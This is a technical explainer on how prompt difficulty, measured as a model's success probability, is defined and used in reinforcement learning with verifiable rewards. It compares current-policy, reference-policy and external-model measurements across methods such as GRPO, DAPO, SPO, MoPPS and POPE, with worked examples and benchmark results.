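# Prompt difficulty in language model training: whose success rate defines it

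## Success probability and the policies it can be measured under

In language model training, prompt difficulty is how hard a prompt is for a particular model. Developers most often express it as the probability that the model answers correctly. A maths problem that the model solves nine times in ten counts as easy, and one that it solves once in fifty counts as hard. This probability helps developers decide which problems to train the model on and how strongly each problem should change it.

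Success probability matters most in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and each update makes the successful attempts more likely. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes RLVR as the newest kind of post-training, the work that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

A success rate belongs to a particular model. One model may solve a problem 40% of the time while another, or the same model a thousand updates later, solves it at a quite different rate. Researchers mostly accept this. *HTPO* (2026), a training method, treats difficulty as relative to the current capabilities of the model in training, and *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 86 works, makes the same point.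 But a training run involves several models at once, so this principle doesn't determine whose success rate to use, and published methods choose different ones.

### Policies, rewards and pass rates

A policy is a language model treated as a probability distribution π(y|x) over possible answers y to a prompt x. A rollout is one answer sampled from that distribution, along with any reasoning that precedes it. Rollouts from the same policy on the same prompt can differ, so the policy's success rate on a single problem can be strictly between 0 and 1.

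A reward is a score for a rollout. In RLVR it is usually binary: r(x,y) = 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, lists the common ways to obtain it: compare the answer with a known solution, run generated code against tests, or check that the output meets a formatting constraint. The success probability of policy π on prompt x is then

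p_π(x) = Pr[ r(x,y) = 1 ], with y drawn from π(·|x).

Since the reward is either 0 or 1, the success probability equals the expected reward. Papers tend to omit the subscript π.

Strictly, the policy includes the settings under which it generates text. Lu, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *MagicBeanStalk*, gave the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b the same maths problems under different limits on response length, without changing its weights. With a limit of 16,000 tokens (word fragments), the model failed every rollout on 33.1% of the problems. With 64,000 tokens, that share fell to 10.6%. The shorter limit cut off answers the model would otherwise have finished, and an unfinished answer scores zero.

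Nobody observes a success probability directly. What trainers have is a pass rate, the share of correct answers in a finite sample of n rollouts. Li, Chen and Lu (2026), in *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, keep the two apart with unusual care, writing p_t(x) for the true probability at training step t and P_t(x) for its estimate. The typical size of the gap between them is the standard error,

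SE = √( p(1−p) / n ),

which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives for the average of any set of right-or-wrong scores. With 8 rollouts at p = 0.5 it comes to about 0.18. With 32 rollouts it is about 0.09, since a fourfold sample halves the error. Eight is a common sample size in training, and four correct answers out of eight are compatible, within two standard errors, with anything from about 0.15 to 0.85.

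The standard error formula is misleading when the observed pass rate is substituted for p and is near 0 or 1. A prompt with no correct answers in eight rollouts gets a standard error of zero, even though a policy with a true success probability of 0.10 fails all eight 43% of the time.

### Which models could supply the number

Success probability can be measured under the current policy, π_θ, which is the model at the present training step, with weights θ. It can also be measured under the slightly older behaviour policy, π_old, which generated the rollouts used in an update. The two differ because trainers reuse data. Lambert describes one to four gradient steps per batch of rollouts as common practice, and the weights change after the first step. Some systems also generate new rollouts while the previous update is still running. Gholipour and colleagues call the gap between the two policies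 policy lag, and a batch has lag k if the policy that generated it is k updates old.

Papers easily blur the distinction between the success probability under the current policy and under the behaviour policy. *MulFeRL* (2026) defines it under the current weights but generates rollouts with the frozen behaviour policy, and uses the same symbol for both probabilities. This does little harm when the lag between the policies is small. Mroueh gives each policy's success probability its own symbol because the formulas in that analysis contain several of them at once.

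The reference policy, π_ref, is a fixed model, usually the checkpoint where reinforcement learning starts. Training often includes a penalty for moving away from it. The reference can also be fixed for only one round at a time, as in the iterative procedure of *DeepSeekMath* (2024), where each new round of training replaces it with a copy of the current model. The optimal policy, π*, would achieve the best possible balance between reward and the penalty for moving away from π_ref. It can be written as a formula, but training only approximates it.

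An external model is any model from outside the training run that a developer uses to score prompts. For example, Lu and colleagues ran GPT-5-nano on a pool of problems, removed those it solved in every rollout, and studied gpt-oss-120b on the rest. A developer can also use a population of models instead of a single one by applying item response theory, a statistical method that assigns each respondent an ability and each question a difficulty.

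A prompt's success probability can differ widely between these candidates. Take a hypothetical competition geometry problem with a numerical answer. The reference policy solves it with probability 0.10, the current policy, partway through training, with probability 0.40, and a stronger external model with probability 0.85. Suppose the developer keeps only prompts with a success probability between 0.2 and 0.8, believing that a model learns little from problems it nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

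| Policy behind the number (illustration) | Success probability | What the filter does |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.10 | Drops the prompt as too hard |
| Current policy | 0.40 | Keeps it |
| External model | 0.85 | Drops it as too easy |

The same problem is too hard, suitable or too easy, and each verdict correctly describes some model.

Sampling noise can make the filter misclassify a prompt. If the developer estimates each probability from eight rollouts, the filter keeps a prompt when two to six of them are correct. It would then wrongly drop the prompt about 11% of the time under the current policy, and wrongly keep it about 19% of the time under the reference policy and 34% under the external model. More rollouts would reduce these errors, but they would not close the gap between the reference policy's success probability of 0.10 and the external model's 0.85, because the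 two models differ in how often they solve the prompt.

Disagreement on this scale does occur in practice, at least for some prompts. On the 15,470 problems left after their GPT-5-nano screen, Lu and colleagues compared that model with gpt-oss-120b, using eight rollouts per problem and the same length limit. The change of model moved 32.3% of the problems between three classes: never solved, sometimes solved and always solved. (Part of that third is noise, since a second set of eight rollouts from the same model would also reclassify some problems.)

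A model's pass rates can also change during its own training. Li and colleagues followed 1,495 grade-school maths problems through a single training run, with 32 rollouts per problem at each checkpoint. Of the 270 problems that began with a pass rate between 0.375 and 0.625, only 56 were in that band at the end. Noise moves some problems out of so narrow a band, but it doesn't explain the rise in the average pass rate over all the tracked problems from 0.66 to 0.80.

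### How a reward becomes an update

Most RLVR methods are policy-gradient methods. The trainer samples a prompt, lets the policy generate a rollout and scores it. A computation then finds the direction in which to change the weights so as to make that rollout more likely, written ∇ log π_θ(y|x). The trainer multiplies this direction by a number that expresses how good the rollout was, averages over many rollouts, and moves the weights a small step along the result. In symbols, the average is

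∇J = E[ ( r(x,y) − b(x) ) · ∇ log π_θ(y|x) ],

where J is the expected reward, E is the average over prompts and rollouts, and b(x) is the baseline. The difference r − b is the advantage. A positive advantage makes an answer more likely and a negative one makes it less likely.

Subtracting a baseline b(x) from the reward doesn't change the gradient on average. A policy's probabilities always sum to one, so raising some means lowering others, and the average of ∇ log π_θ(y|x) over the policy's own answers is zero. Multiplying that average by b(x) still gives zero. Lambert notes that this holds for any baseline that depends on the prompt but not on the sampled answer. Gradient estimates from individual rollouts vary widely, and subtracting roughly the expected reward reduces that variation.

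The expected reward is the natural choice for the baseline b, and with binary rewards it equals the success probability. For the invented prompt under the current policy, b = 0.40. A correct answer then has an advantage of 0.60 and an incorrect one has an advantage of −0.40, so the expected advantage is 0.40 × 0.60 − 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), an older standard algorithm, trains a second network to predict the expected reward. *DeepSeekMath* introduced a cheaper substitute, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each prompt the behaviour policy generates a group of G rollouts, with rewards r₁ to r_G, and the advantage of rollout i is

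A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G).

The baseline is the group mean, which with binary rewards is the behaviour policy's pass rate. Suppose three of eight rollouts on the invented prompt are correct. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation about 0.48, so each correct answer receives an advantage of about 1.29 and each incorrect one about −0.77. Mroueh shows that for very large groups the advantages approach √((1−p)/p) and −√(p/(1−p)), where p is the behaviour policy's success probability. Advantages are therefore large and positive for rare successes and large and negative for rare failures.

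When a group's rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, their rewards are equal, so every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to this part of the update. Gholipour and colleagues give the probability of such a group as p^G + (1−p)^G, assuming independent rollouts. With G = 8, this is about 2% at a success probability of 0.40, 27% at 0.85 and 43% at 0.10. Lu and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b produced groups of eight with both correct and incorrect rollouts on only 12.2% of roughly 78,000 open-source maths problems.

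GRPO's division by the standard deviation implicitly weights prompts by difficulty. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) writes the average update for a prompt as c(p)·∇p, where p is the success probability, ∇p is the direction that raises it fastest, and c(p) is a difficulty weight that depends only on p. Without the division, c(p) = 1. With it, c(p) = 1/√(p(1−p)) for large groups, which is smallest at p = 0.5 and grows as p approaches 0 or 1.

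### The KL penalty, the optimal policy and preference losses

Many training objectives also hold the policy near its starting point. The standard form asks for the policy that maximises

E[ r(x,y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ). The constant β sets the price of moving away; *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. For a given reward function the problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, take as their starting point:

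π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x,y)/β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. With a binary reward, we get the optimal policy from the reference policy by multiplying the probability of every correct answer by e^(1/β), then dividing all the probabilities by Z(x). The correct answers keep their proportions to one another, and the reference policy's success probability and β determine the optimal policy's success probability. A large β keeps the optimal policy close to the reference policy. A small β moves nearly all the probability to correct answers, provided the reference policy gives at least one of them a nonzero probability.

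The formula above assumes a KL penalty, but Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now omit it. Without the penalty, π_ref drops out of the objective and the formula no longer gives the optimal policy.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, uses the same solution to avoid reinforcement learning. Its data are preference pairs: two answers to one prompt, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. A standard model of choice, the Bradley–Terry model, takes the probability of that preference to be σ( r(x,y_w) − r(x,y_l) ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Solving the formula for π* for the reward gives

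r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Z(x) is a sum over all possible answers and very expensive to estimate. But it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both answers and cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. Putting the trainable policy π_θ in the place of π* gives the DPO loss for one pair:

L = −log σ( β log[ π_θ(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ] − β log[ π_θ(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ] ).

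Training lowers L by making the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the reference policy. The loss contains no success probability, but one can still enter through a weight added for each prompt or through the choice of policy that generates the pairs. In the original recipe, the reference policy generates them. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts this kind of fixed dataset with online variants, in which a behaviour policy supplies new pairs during training.

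### What trainers do with the number

Success probabilities have three main uses in this literature, and the first is choosing prompts. *S²R* (2025), a method for teaching models to check their own work, got its most stable results from prompts with a pass rate between 0.1 and 0.7. *ReNCE* (2026) admits a prompt to a batch only if some rollouts are correct and at least half are incorrect, and it permanently removes any prompt whose pass rate exceeds 0.8. This removal rule would make the choice of policy hard to undo, because the invented prompt would stay in the pool if its pass rate were measured under the current policy (0.40) but would be permanently removed if it were measured under the external model (0.85).

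Trainers also use success probability to predict the reward when setting baselines and to decide how much each prompt counts in the loss. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), for example, proposes larger weights for prompts on which the current policy rarely succeeds.

An error in the success probability affects these uses differently. A baseline that is wrong but depends only on the prompt doesn't change the average update, whereas a wrong weight does, and a wrong filter can keep a prompt out of training altogether. A developer can measure a fixed model's success probability once, before training begins, but the current policy's success probability changes with every update, so tracking it takes more computation. We therefore need to know which policy's success probability each use requires, and whether a different choice would produce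 a noticeably different model.

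## The case for the current policy

Every update changes the model as it stands at that step, so one natural view is that difficulty should mean difficulty for that model, at that moment. *HTPO* takes this view and measures difficulty as a failure rate,

diff(x; π_θ) = 1 − (number of correct rollouts) / G,

in a group of G = 16 rollouts. A prompt with a failure rate above 0.5 counts as hard, and any other prompt counts as easy.

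The label changes how the model learns from its answers. On hard prompts, HTPO favours exploration by strengthening the update, in correct answers, at tokens where the model had spread its probability over many continuations. On easy prompts, it favours the solutions the model already produces and ignores some of these uncertain tokens. A prompt's label can change during training. The invented geometry problem, with a success probability of 0.10 at the start and 0.40 partway through, would count as hard at both points, sampling noise aside, and as easy once the model solved it more than half the time.

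An experiment with the threshold gives this split some support. With the threshold at 0.5, the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B-Base averaged 36.0% on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition. Treating every prompt as hard gave 33.7%, and treating every prompt as easy gave 33.6%. But the evidence is weak because most of the gain disappears when the threshold moves by 0.1, with thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6 giving only 34.4% and 34.1%. The experiment also didn't test splitting the prompts by a fixed model's failure rate, so it can't show that the current policy's failure rate is the right one to use.

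The broader case for the current policy is partly that it saves compute. GRPO and related methods already need eight or sixteen rollouts per prompt to compute advantages, and the pass rate can be calculated from those same rollouts. Measuring the prompt's difficulty under a reference policy or an external model takes a separate round of generation.

Another reason to measure difficulty with the current policy is that a prompt's usefulness depends on how much its rewards vary. The variance of a binary reward is p(1−p), where p is the success probability under the policy that generated the rollouts. This peaks at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at p = 0 and p = 1. If the starting checkpoint solved a prompt half the time but the current model always solves it, the new rollouts contain no wrong answers to contrast with the right ones.

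Not all developers want to keep the model near the reference policy. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) dropped the KL penalty in *DAPO*, arguing that training a model to reason at length moves it far from its starting point anyway.

Strictly speaking, these pass rates belong to the behaviour policy, the version of the model that generated the rollouts. HTPO makes four updates from each batch of rollouts and DAPO makes sixteen, so at the last update the pass rate is three updates old in HTPO and fifteen in DAPO. This matters little if one batch barely changes the model.

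### Groups with a single outcome

GRPO learns nothing from a uniform group, one whose rollouts are all correct or all incorrect, even though such a group can hold information. The starting checkpoint has a success probability of 0.10 on the invented prompt, so it fails all eight rollouts 43% of the time. If the baseline were the true success probability, each failure would have an advantage of 0 − 0.10 = −0.10, and the update would push the model weakly away from those eight wrong answers. But GRPO uses the group mean as the baseline, which here is 0, so each advantage is 0 − 0 = 0 and the eight rollouts don't change the model.

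The signal disappears because the baseline is computed from the same eight rewards it is compared with. A perfect baseline would also give zero only if the true success probability were exactly 0 or 1.

Yu and colleagues explain that uniform groups also make the batch's gradient smaller and noisier, because fewer prompts contribute to it. The problem grows as the model improves, because there are more prompts that it solves on every attempt. In *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, Xu and Ding (2025) report that the share of rollouts in uniform groups rose from roughly 60% to over 80% during a GRPO run with groups of eight.

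### Dynamic sampling

DAPO's remedy is dynamic sampling. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, generates 16 rollouts for each, and discards every prompt whose rollouts all received the same reward. It repeats this with more prompts until the prompts it has kept fill a batch, then updates the model. A discarded prompt stays in the dataset, so the trainer may draw it again later, when the model may do better or worse on it.

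Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-32B with GRPO, adding their techniques one after another and testing the model on AIME 2024. Plain GRPO reached 30%. Four changes to the loss and the treatment of overlong answers raised the score to 42%, and dynamic sampling then raised it to 50%. This last gain was the largest from any single change, but it was measured with the other four already in place, so dynamic sampling alone might add more or less.

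The price is extra generation. Xu and Ding put the expected number of rollouts before both outcomes have appeared at 1/(p(1−p)) − 1, and a short derivation confirms it. With probability p the first rollout is correct, and the trainer then waits for a failure, which takes 1/(1−p) more rollouts on average. With probability 1−p the first rollout is incorrect, and the wait for a success takes 1/p more. Hence

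E[N] = p·( 1 + 1/(1−p) ) + (1−p)·( 1 + 1/p ) = 1/( p(1−p) ) − 1.

N includes the first rollout. N is 3 at p = 0.5 and about 10.1 at p = 0.1, or about 9.1 rollouts after the first.

The formula is correct, but it describes a trainer who keeps sampling answers to the same prompt until both outcomes appear. Xu and Ding attribute that procedure to DAPO, but DAPO's own algorithm moves on to other prompts. If a share m of groups in the whole pool is mixed, DAPO's algorithm needs G/m rollouts on average for each usable prompt. Lu and colleagues found that 12.2% of groups were mixed for gpt-oss-120b with groups of eight, which would mean about 66 rollouts per usable prompt.

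Yu and colleagues argue that discarding rollouts hardly increases training time. In a system that waits for all rollouts to finish, the few longest answers determine the generation time, and the model needs fewer updates to reach the same score. However, every discarded rollout still adds to the total computation.

| Success probability p (the same for 1−p) | Uniform groups of 8 | Uniform groups of 16 | Expected rollouts until both outcomes appear |
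|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.8% | under 0.01% | 3.0 |
| 0.30 | 5.8% | 0.3% | 3.8 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 19% | 10.1 |
| 0.05 | 66% | 44% | 20.1 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 85% | 100.0 |

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) raises a different objection, which the table makes concrete. With groups of 16, a prompt at p = 0.30 almost always survives the filter, while one at p = 0.01 survives 15% of the time. Dynamic sampling therefore concentrates training on prompts of middling difficulty and may hold the model back on problems at the edge of its abilities. The alternative in *Reinforce-Ada* is to spend more rollouts on the harder prompts. This accepts the current policy as the measure of difficulty but draws the opposite conclusion from a low pass rate. (Discarding uniform groups can also bias the average update, which is a separate problem.)

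### Running estimates

Group-based methods estimate a prompt's success probability from scratch with each group of rollouts, then discard the estimate. Xu and Ding's method, Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO), instead generates one rollout per prompt and takes the baseline from a stored running estimate for that prompt. This estimate is meant to track the current policy's success probability, but it necessarily relies on answers from past policies.

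The tracker stores two numbers for each prompt, α and β, which act as counts of past successes and failures. They are the parameters of a Beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability. The estimate is its mean,

v = α / (α + β).

Before training, the initial policy answers each prompt eight times, and the pass rate becomes the first estimate, v₀. The tracker gives this estimate the weight of eight observations, so α₀ = 8v₀ and β₀ = 8(1−v₀). The estimate starts as the success rate of a fixed model, the starting checkpoint, and moves towards that of the current policy only as later results are added.

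When the trainer next selects the prompt, the current policy generates one rollout with reward r. The advantage is r − v, computed with the estimate from before this rollout, so that the baseline doesn't depend on the answer it judges. SPO then rescales the advantages across the whole batch, and the tracker updates its counts:

α ← ρα + r,

β ← ρβ + (1 − r).

The factor ρ discounts old evidence according to how far the policy has moved:

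ρ = 2^(−D/D_half).

D is the KL divergence between the current policy and the policy that last answered this prompt, and D_half is a constant that sets the rate of forgetting. Xu and Ding keep ρ between 0.875 and 0.96.

If the starting checkpoint solved the invented geometry problem once in eight attempts, then v₀ = 0.125, α₀ = 1 and β₀ = 7. When the trainer selects the problem again some updates later, the policy has drifted by a tenth of D_half, so ρ = 2^(−0.1) ≈ 0.933. If the new rollout is correct, its advantage is 1 − 0.125 = 0.875, which pushes the model strongly towards this answer. The counts become α = 0.933 + 1 = 1.933 and β = 0.933 × 7 = 6.531, and the estimate rises to 1.933/8.464 ≈ 0.228. If the rollout is incorrect, its advantage is −0.125 and the estimate falls to about 0.110. Either result changes the model, whereas a GRPO group of eight failures would not.

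Under the formula alone, a drift of D_half would halve the old counts, but ρ reaches its floor of 0.875 at about a fifth of that drift. The tracker therefore keeps at least 87.5% of its old evidence, however much the model has changed since the last visit to a prompt. At this fastest rate of forgetting, each new result has a weight of one eighth, and the estimate closes half of any gap to the true value in about five visits. At the slowest rate, once the memory has settled at 25 observations, this takes about 17 visits.

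Xu and Ding trained on the English part of the DAPO dataset, with 2,048 prompts per iteration. The full dataset has 17,000 problems, so if the trainer chose prompts evenly, each would return about every eight iterations or sooner, and five visits would take up to roughly 40 iterations. If a prompt's success probability rose quickly from 0.10 to 0.40, the tracker's estimate would reflect an earlier, weaker model for much of that time.

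In return, the tracker's estimate is less noisy than the pass rate of a single GRPO group, which has only eight rollouts. If the success probability stayed constant, the tracker's error would settle at the level of a pass rate computed from 15 rollouts at the fastest forgetting rate, and from 49 at the slowest.

The stored estimates also let the trainer choose prompts before generating anything. SPO draws each prompt with a weight proportional to

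√( v(1−v) ) + 0.05.

This rule favours prompts near v = 0.5, and the constant ensures that every prompt can still be selected. But if the model fails a prompt in all eight initial attempts, the tracker starts with α₀ = 0 and v₀ = 0, even when the true success probability is 0.10. The trainer then selects that prompt only one eleventh as often as a prompt at 0.5. Until the first success, each failure has an advantage of 0 − 0 = 0 before the batch-wide rescaling, much as in a uniform group. The first success, if it comes, has an advantage of 1.

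### What SPO achieved against GRPO

Xu and Ding compared GRPO and SPO on Qwen3-8B, which could run Python code while solving problems. Each method used 2,048 rollouts per iteration. GRPO generated eight for each of 256 prompts, while SPO generated one for each of 2,048 prompts. They tested the models on five sets of competition problems, with 32 answers per problem, and measured avg@32, the share of answers that are correct, and maj@32, the share of problems on which the most common answer is correct.

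| Model | maj@32 | avg@32 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 57.1 | 48.1 |
| After GRPO | 60.4 | 55.7 |
| After SPO | 63.8 | 56.0 |

SPO leads GRPO by 3.4 points on majority votes and is ahead on all five sets. On avg@32 it leads by 0.3 points, and GRPO does better on two of the five. Since avg@32 estimates the model's success probability, which both methods train, the two are nearly equal on the training objective, and SPO has a clearer gain in how often the correct answer wins the vote.

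SPO also differs from the GRPO run in several ways at once. It uses a different baseline, rescales advantages differently and favors certain prompts, while the GRPO run lacked dynamic sampling, as its high share of uniform groups shows. Xu and Ding did test the tracker separately. Its baseline cut the variance of the learning signal by nearly half compared with raw rewards, and removing it substantially lowered accuracy on AIME 2025. Starting the tracker without the eight initial rollouts made early training unstable and led to a worse final model. The moving baseline also did better than a static one. A good estimate of each prompt's success probability therefore helps SPO, though the main results don't isolate how much it contributes.

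### Predicting difficulty to save rollouts

A running estimate can also replace the compute-intensive part of dynamic sampling. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces Model Predictive Prompt Selection (MoPPS), which predicts the current policy's success probability and generates rollouts only for the prompts it selects. Training then proceeds with GRPO or another standard algorithm, so the estimate determines which prompts the model trains on but is not used as a baseline.

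MoPPS also stores a Beta distribution for each prompt, starting from α = β = 1, which treats every success probability as equally likely. After a group of k rollouts with s successes, the update is

α ← λα + (1−λ)·1 + s,

β ← λβ + (1−λ)·1 + k − s.

MoPPS discounts old results by a constant factor λ, between 0 and 1, however much the policy has changed, whereas SPO discounts them faster when the policy has changed more. MoPPS also pulls old counts back towards their starting value of 1, so its estimated success rate can never be exactly zero.

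The trainer chooses a batch by drawing one random value from each candidate prompt's distribution and taking the prompts whose values fall closest to a target, typically 0.5. Earlier experiments with online filtering suggested that prompts near 0.5 are the most useful. The random draw gives prompts whose success rates are still uncertain another chance, in case their early failures were bad luck. For example, a new prompt that fails all eight of its first rollouts has α = 1 and β = 9, with a mean of 0.10, but about 4% of its draws exceed 0.3.

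Qu and colleagues trained two models on competition maths and compared MoPPS with random selection and with dynamic sampling. They measured accuracy as the average over five maths benchmarks.

| Selection method | 1.5-billion-parameter model: accuracy | Rollouts | 7-billion-parameter model: accuracy | Rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 48.57% | 737,000 | 59.31% | 287,000 |
| Dynamic sampling | 52.00% | 2,933,000 | 62.42% | 1,147,000 |
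| MoPPS | 51.83% | 737,000 | 62.20% | 287,000 |

MoPPS came within about 0.2 points of dynamic sampling while using a quarter of the rollouts. Its predictions of pass rates were far from perfect, though their rank correlation with the measured rates stayed above 0.5 once training was under way. A trainer evidently needs only a rough ordering of prompts by difficulty to choose useful ones.

Qu and colleagues also prove a bound on the prediction error, but it offers little reassurance. If the true success probability moves by at most δ per step, the error at step t is, with a probability that depends on k and η, less than

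λ·( previous error + δ ) + (1−λ)/2 + η.

Applied repeatedly, this bound approaches 1/2 + (λδ + η)/(1−λ). A predictor that always answered 0.5 would never be wrong by more than 1/2, so in the long run the bound is weaker than the guarantee from a constant guess. The argument therefore rests on the measured correlations and training results.

One variant estimated each prompt's difficulty from the base model's pass rate before training and never updated the estimates. It did reasonably well early in training. Later, its predictions drifted away from the measured pass rates and the model's accuracy fell, while the version with updates kept improving.

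GRESO, a method by Zheng and colleagues, is designed for the same saving. As Xu and Ding describe it, the method uses prompts' past rewards to predict which ones will be uninformative and skips them before generating rollouts. Qu and colleagues place it among methods that filter once per epoch (one pass through the dataset), and argue that this adapts more slowly than their own method, MoPPS, which selects prompts at every step. Both methods aim to select prompts that are useful to the model now, but they differ in how old the evidence for each selection can be.

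### Noise in small groups

A critic can reply that a handful of rollouts estimates the current policy's success rate too crudely to count as measuring it. HTPO, which splits prompts into easy and hard, can misclassify a prompt for this reason. The invented prompt has a success probability of 0.40 partway through training, so it should count as hard. But in a group of 16 rollouts, eight or more will be correct about 28% of the time, and HTPO will then treat the prompt as easy.

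Defenders can answer that the mistake is short-lived. The next time the prompt comes up, the trainer draws a new group and computes a new label, whereas an error in a filter applied once before training lasts for the whole run. This argument holds for labels and weights that the trainer recomputes each time. It is weaker for SPO's selection rule, where an unlucky start makes the trainer less likely to measure the prompt again.

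The other answer is to combine results from several visits to a prompt, as SPO and MoPPS do. Giving older results more weight makes the estimate less noisy, but also makes it reflect an earlier version of the model. The best balance depends on how fast the policy is changing, which is a reason to use something like SPO's drift-dependent discount, although the narrow limits on ρ keep that discount from varying much.

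### Prompts the model never solves

A more serious difficulty arises when the current policy's success probability is close to zero. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter model, 32 attempts at each problem in the DAPO dataset. It produced a correct answer to fewer than half of the problems. The current policy's pass rate was zero on all the others, so pass rate could not be used to distinguish problems slightly out of reach from hopeless ones.

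Qu, Setlur and colleagues assembled a set of problems that the model failed in all 128 attempts, with up to 32,000 tokens per attempt. (The model's true success rate on these problems may not be zero, since a problem it solves 2.3% of the time would still produce 128 straight failures about once in twenty times.) Ordinary reinforcement learning eventually found a correct answer to roughly 6% of them. Obvious remedies did not help. Rewarding more varied output made the model's text increasingly random without making more problems solvable. Adding easier problems sped up progress at first but led to a lower plateau, because training concentrated on the problems that already earned rewards.

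Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE) gives the model the opening of a human-written solution. For each hard problem, the developers try openings of increasing length and keep the shortest one from which the base model succeeds at least once. If none works, they use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution. The model trains on equal numbers of problems with and without this help. The current policy generates every rollout, and the model learns to continue from the human text but not to reproduce it.

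POPE solved 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. On recent competition problems, up to 58% of POPE's single attempts were correct, compared with 48% for the base model.

It is less obvious why practice with help should improve performance without it. The proposed explanation is that the model often revisits the opening steps while it works, and so learns to succeed from positions it can also reach on its own. To test this, Qu, Setlur and colleagues instructed the model not to repeat or revisit the given text. Performance with help improved, but performance without it got worse, as expected if the explanation is right.

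POPE keeps the current policy and changes the prompt. A problem with half a page of solution attached is a different prompt, and the current policy's success probability on it can be well above zero even when it is not on the bare problem. This restores the training signal, but the current policy's success rate couldn't determine which problems should get help or how much, so POPE used the base model's record and a human solution to decide.

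Another option is to wait, since a problem the model cannot solve now may become solvable later. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Buffer Matters*, set aside prompts with very low pass rates and retest them at regular intervals with the current policy. A prompt returns to training if its pass rate has risen above a threshold but is still below 1. They report that their method solved 40.7% of the problems that the base models consistently failed.

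The method builds each batch using pass rates from three policies. It admits new prompts by their pass rate under a slightly delayed policy and set-aside prompts by their pass rate under the current one, and it reuses recent groups by the pass rate recorded when an earlier policy generated them. Only the set-aside prompts need the extra rollouts, because their old failures are poor evidence of how the current model would do. But the store of difficult prompts holds only one batch's worth and drops the oldest first, so prompts can't stay there long while the model improves.

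### Old rollouts and hard prompts

Policy lag also builds up in asynchronous systems, which keep generating rollouts during training to avoid waiting for the slowest ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (Li, Ling and colleagues, 2026) divides this lag into two parts: generation staleness, which builds up while the model writes an answer, and waiting staleness, which builds up while the finished answer sits in a queue.

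Suppose version 10 of a model writes the first half of an answer, version 12 writes the rest, and the trainer uses the answer at version 15. When the answer was finished, the first half was two versions old and the second half was current, so generation staleness averages 1. The wait before training adds 3, for a total of 4.

Trainers have good reason to limit the age of rollouts. In experiments with Qwen3-8B, Li, Ling and colleagues found that allowing older rollouts slowed early learning, most of all when the limit was eight updates. The simplest safeguard is to discard the oldest rollouts. But hard problems tend to need longer answers, which span more updates. In a test with a fixed policy on maths problems that involved running code, groups with lower pass rates tended to contain older rollouts. Filtering by age can therefore unintentionally make the dataset easier by removing hard prompts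 disproportionately.

One training run fits this account. When Li, Ling and colleagues discarded rollouts by age alone, the model earned higher rewards late in training than in an ordinary synchronous run. They suggest that part of the increase may have come from easier data. This evidence is indirect, because higher rewards could also mean better learning.

Pool-Aware Control of Effective Staleness (PACE) measures how much the policy has changed on each answer. When the model's weights change partway through an answer, the system computes the probability that the new version assigns to the text already written. If the probabilities have barely moved, PACE counts little of the generation time toward staleness. It still counts the waiting time in full, and it discards more rollouts when the queue is too long.

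| Training method | Qwen3-8B, maths without tools | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths with code |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 41.07% | 45.06% |
| Asynchronous, no filter | 36.34% | 29.24% |
| Asynchronous, filter by age | 39.20% | 45.82% |
| Asynchronous, PACE | 41.29% | 47.91% |

These are average accuracies on six maths benchmarks, each taken at the best checkpoint within the first 300 steps. Filtering by age was much better than not filtering, so any bias it introduced did not outweigh the benefit of fresher data. PACE added about two points more in both settings. Keeping more hard prompts may explain that gain, but a better measure of policy change could also help for reasons unrelated to difficulty.

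## The case for the fixed reference policy

Trainers discount old results, retest failed prompts and limit the age of rollouts because the current policy's success probability keeps changing. They can avoid much of this work by measuring each prompt's success rate under the reference policy once, before training.

A measurement made only once can use many rollouts per prompt. With 64 rollouts, the standard error at a success probability of 0.5 is about 0.06, compared with 0.18 for a group of eight. The reference policy has a success probability of 0.10 on the invented geometry prompt, so it often fails eight times in a row but would fail 64 times in a row only about 0.1% of the time.

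Measuring difficulty with a fixed reference policy adds no compute to the training run itself. Developers can reuse the scores in any run that starts from the same checkpoint, so a team comparing five algorithms from that checkpoint needs only one set of scores.

Training also can't change a fixed score. A stored baseline of 0.10 stays at 0.10 whatever the new rollouts look like, so a group of eight failures still changes the model, whereas in GRPO it would not. A fixed score avoids the feedback loop in SPO, where an unlucky early estimate makes the trainer less likely to measure the prompt again.

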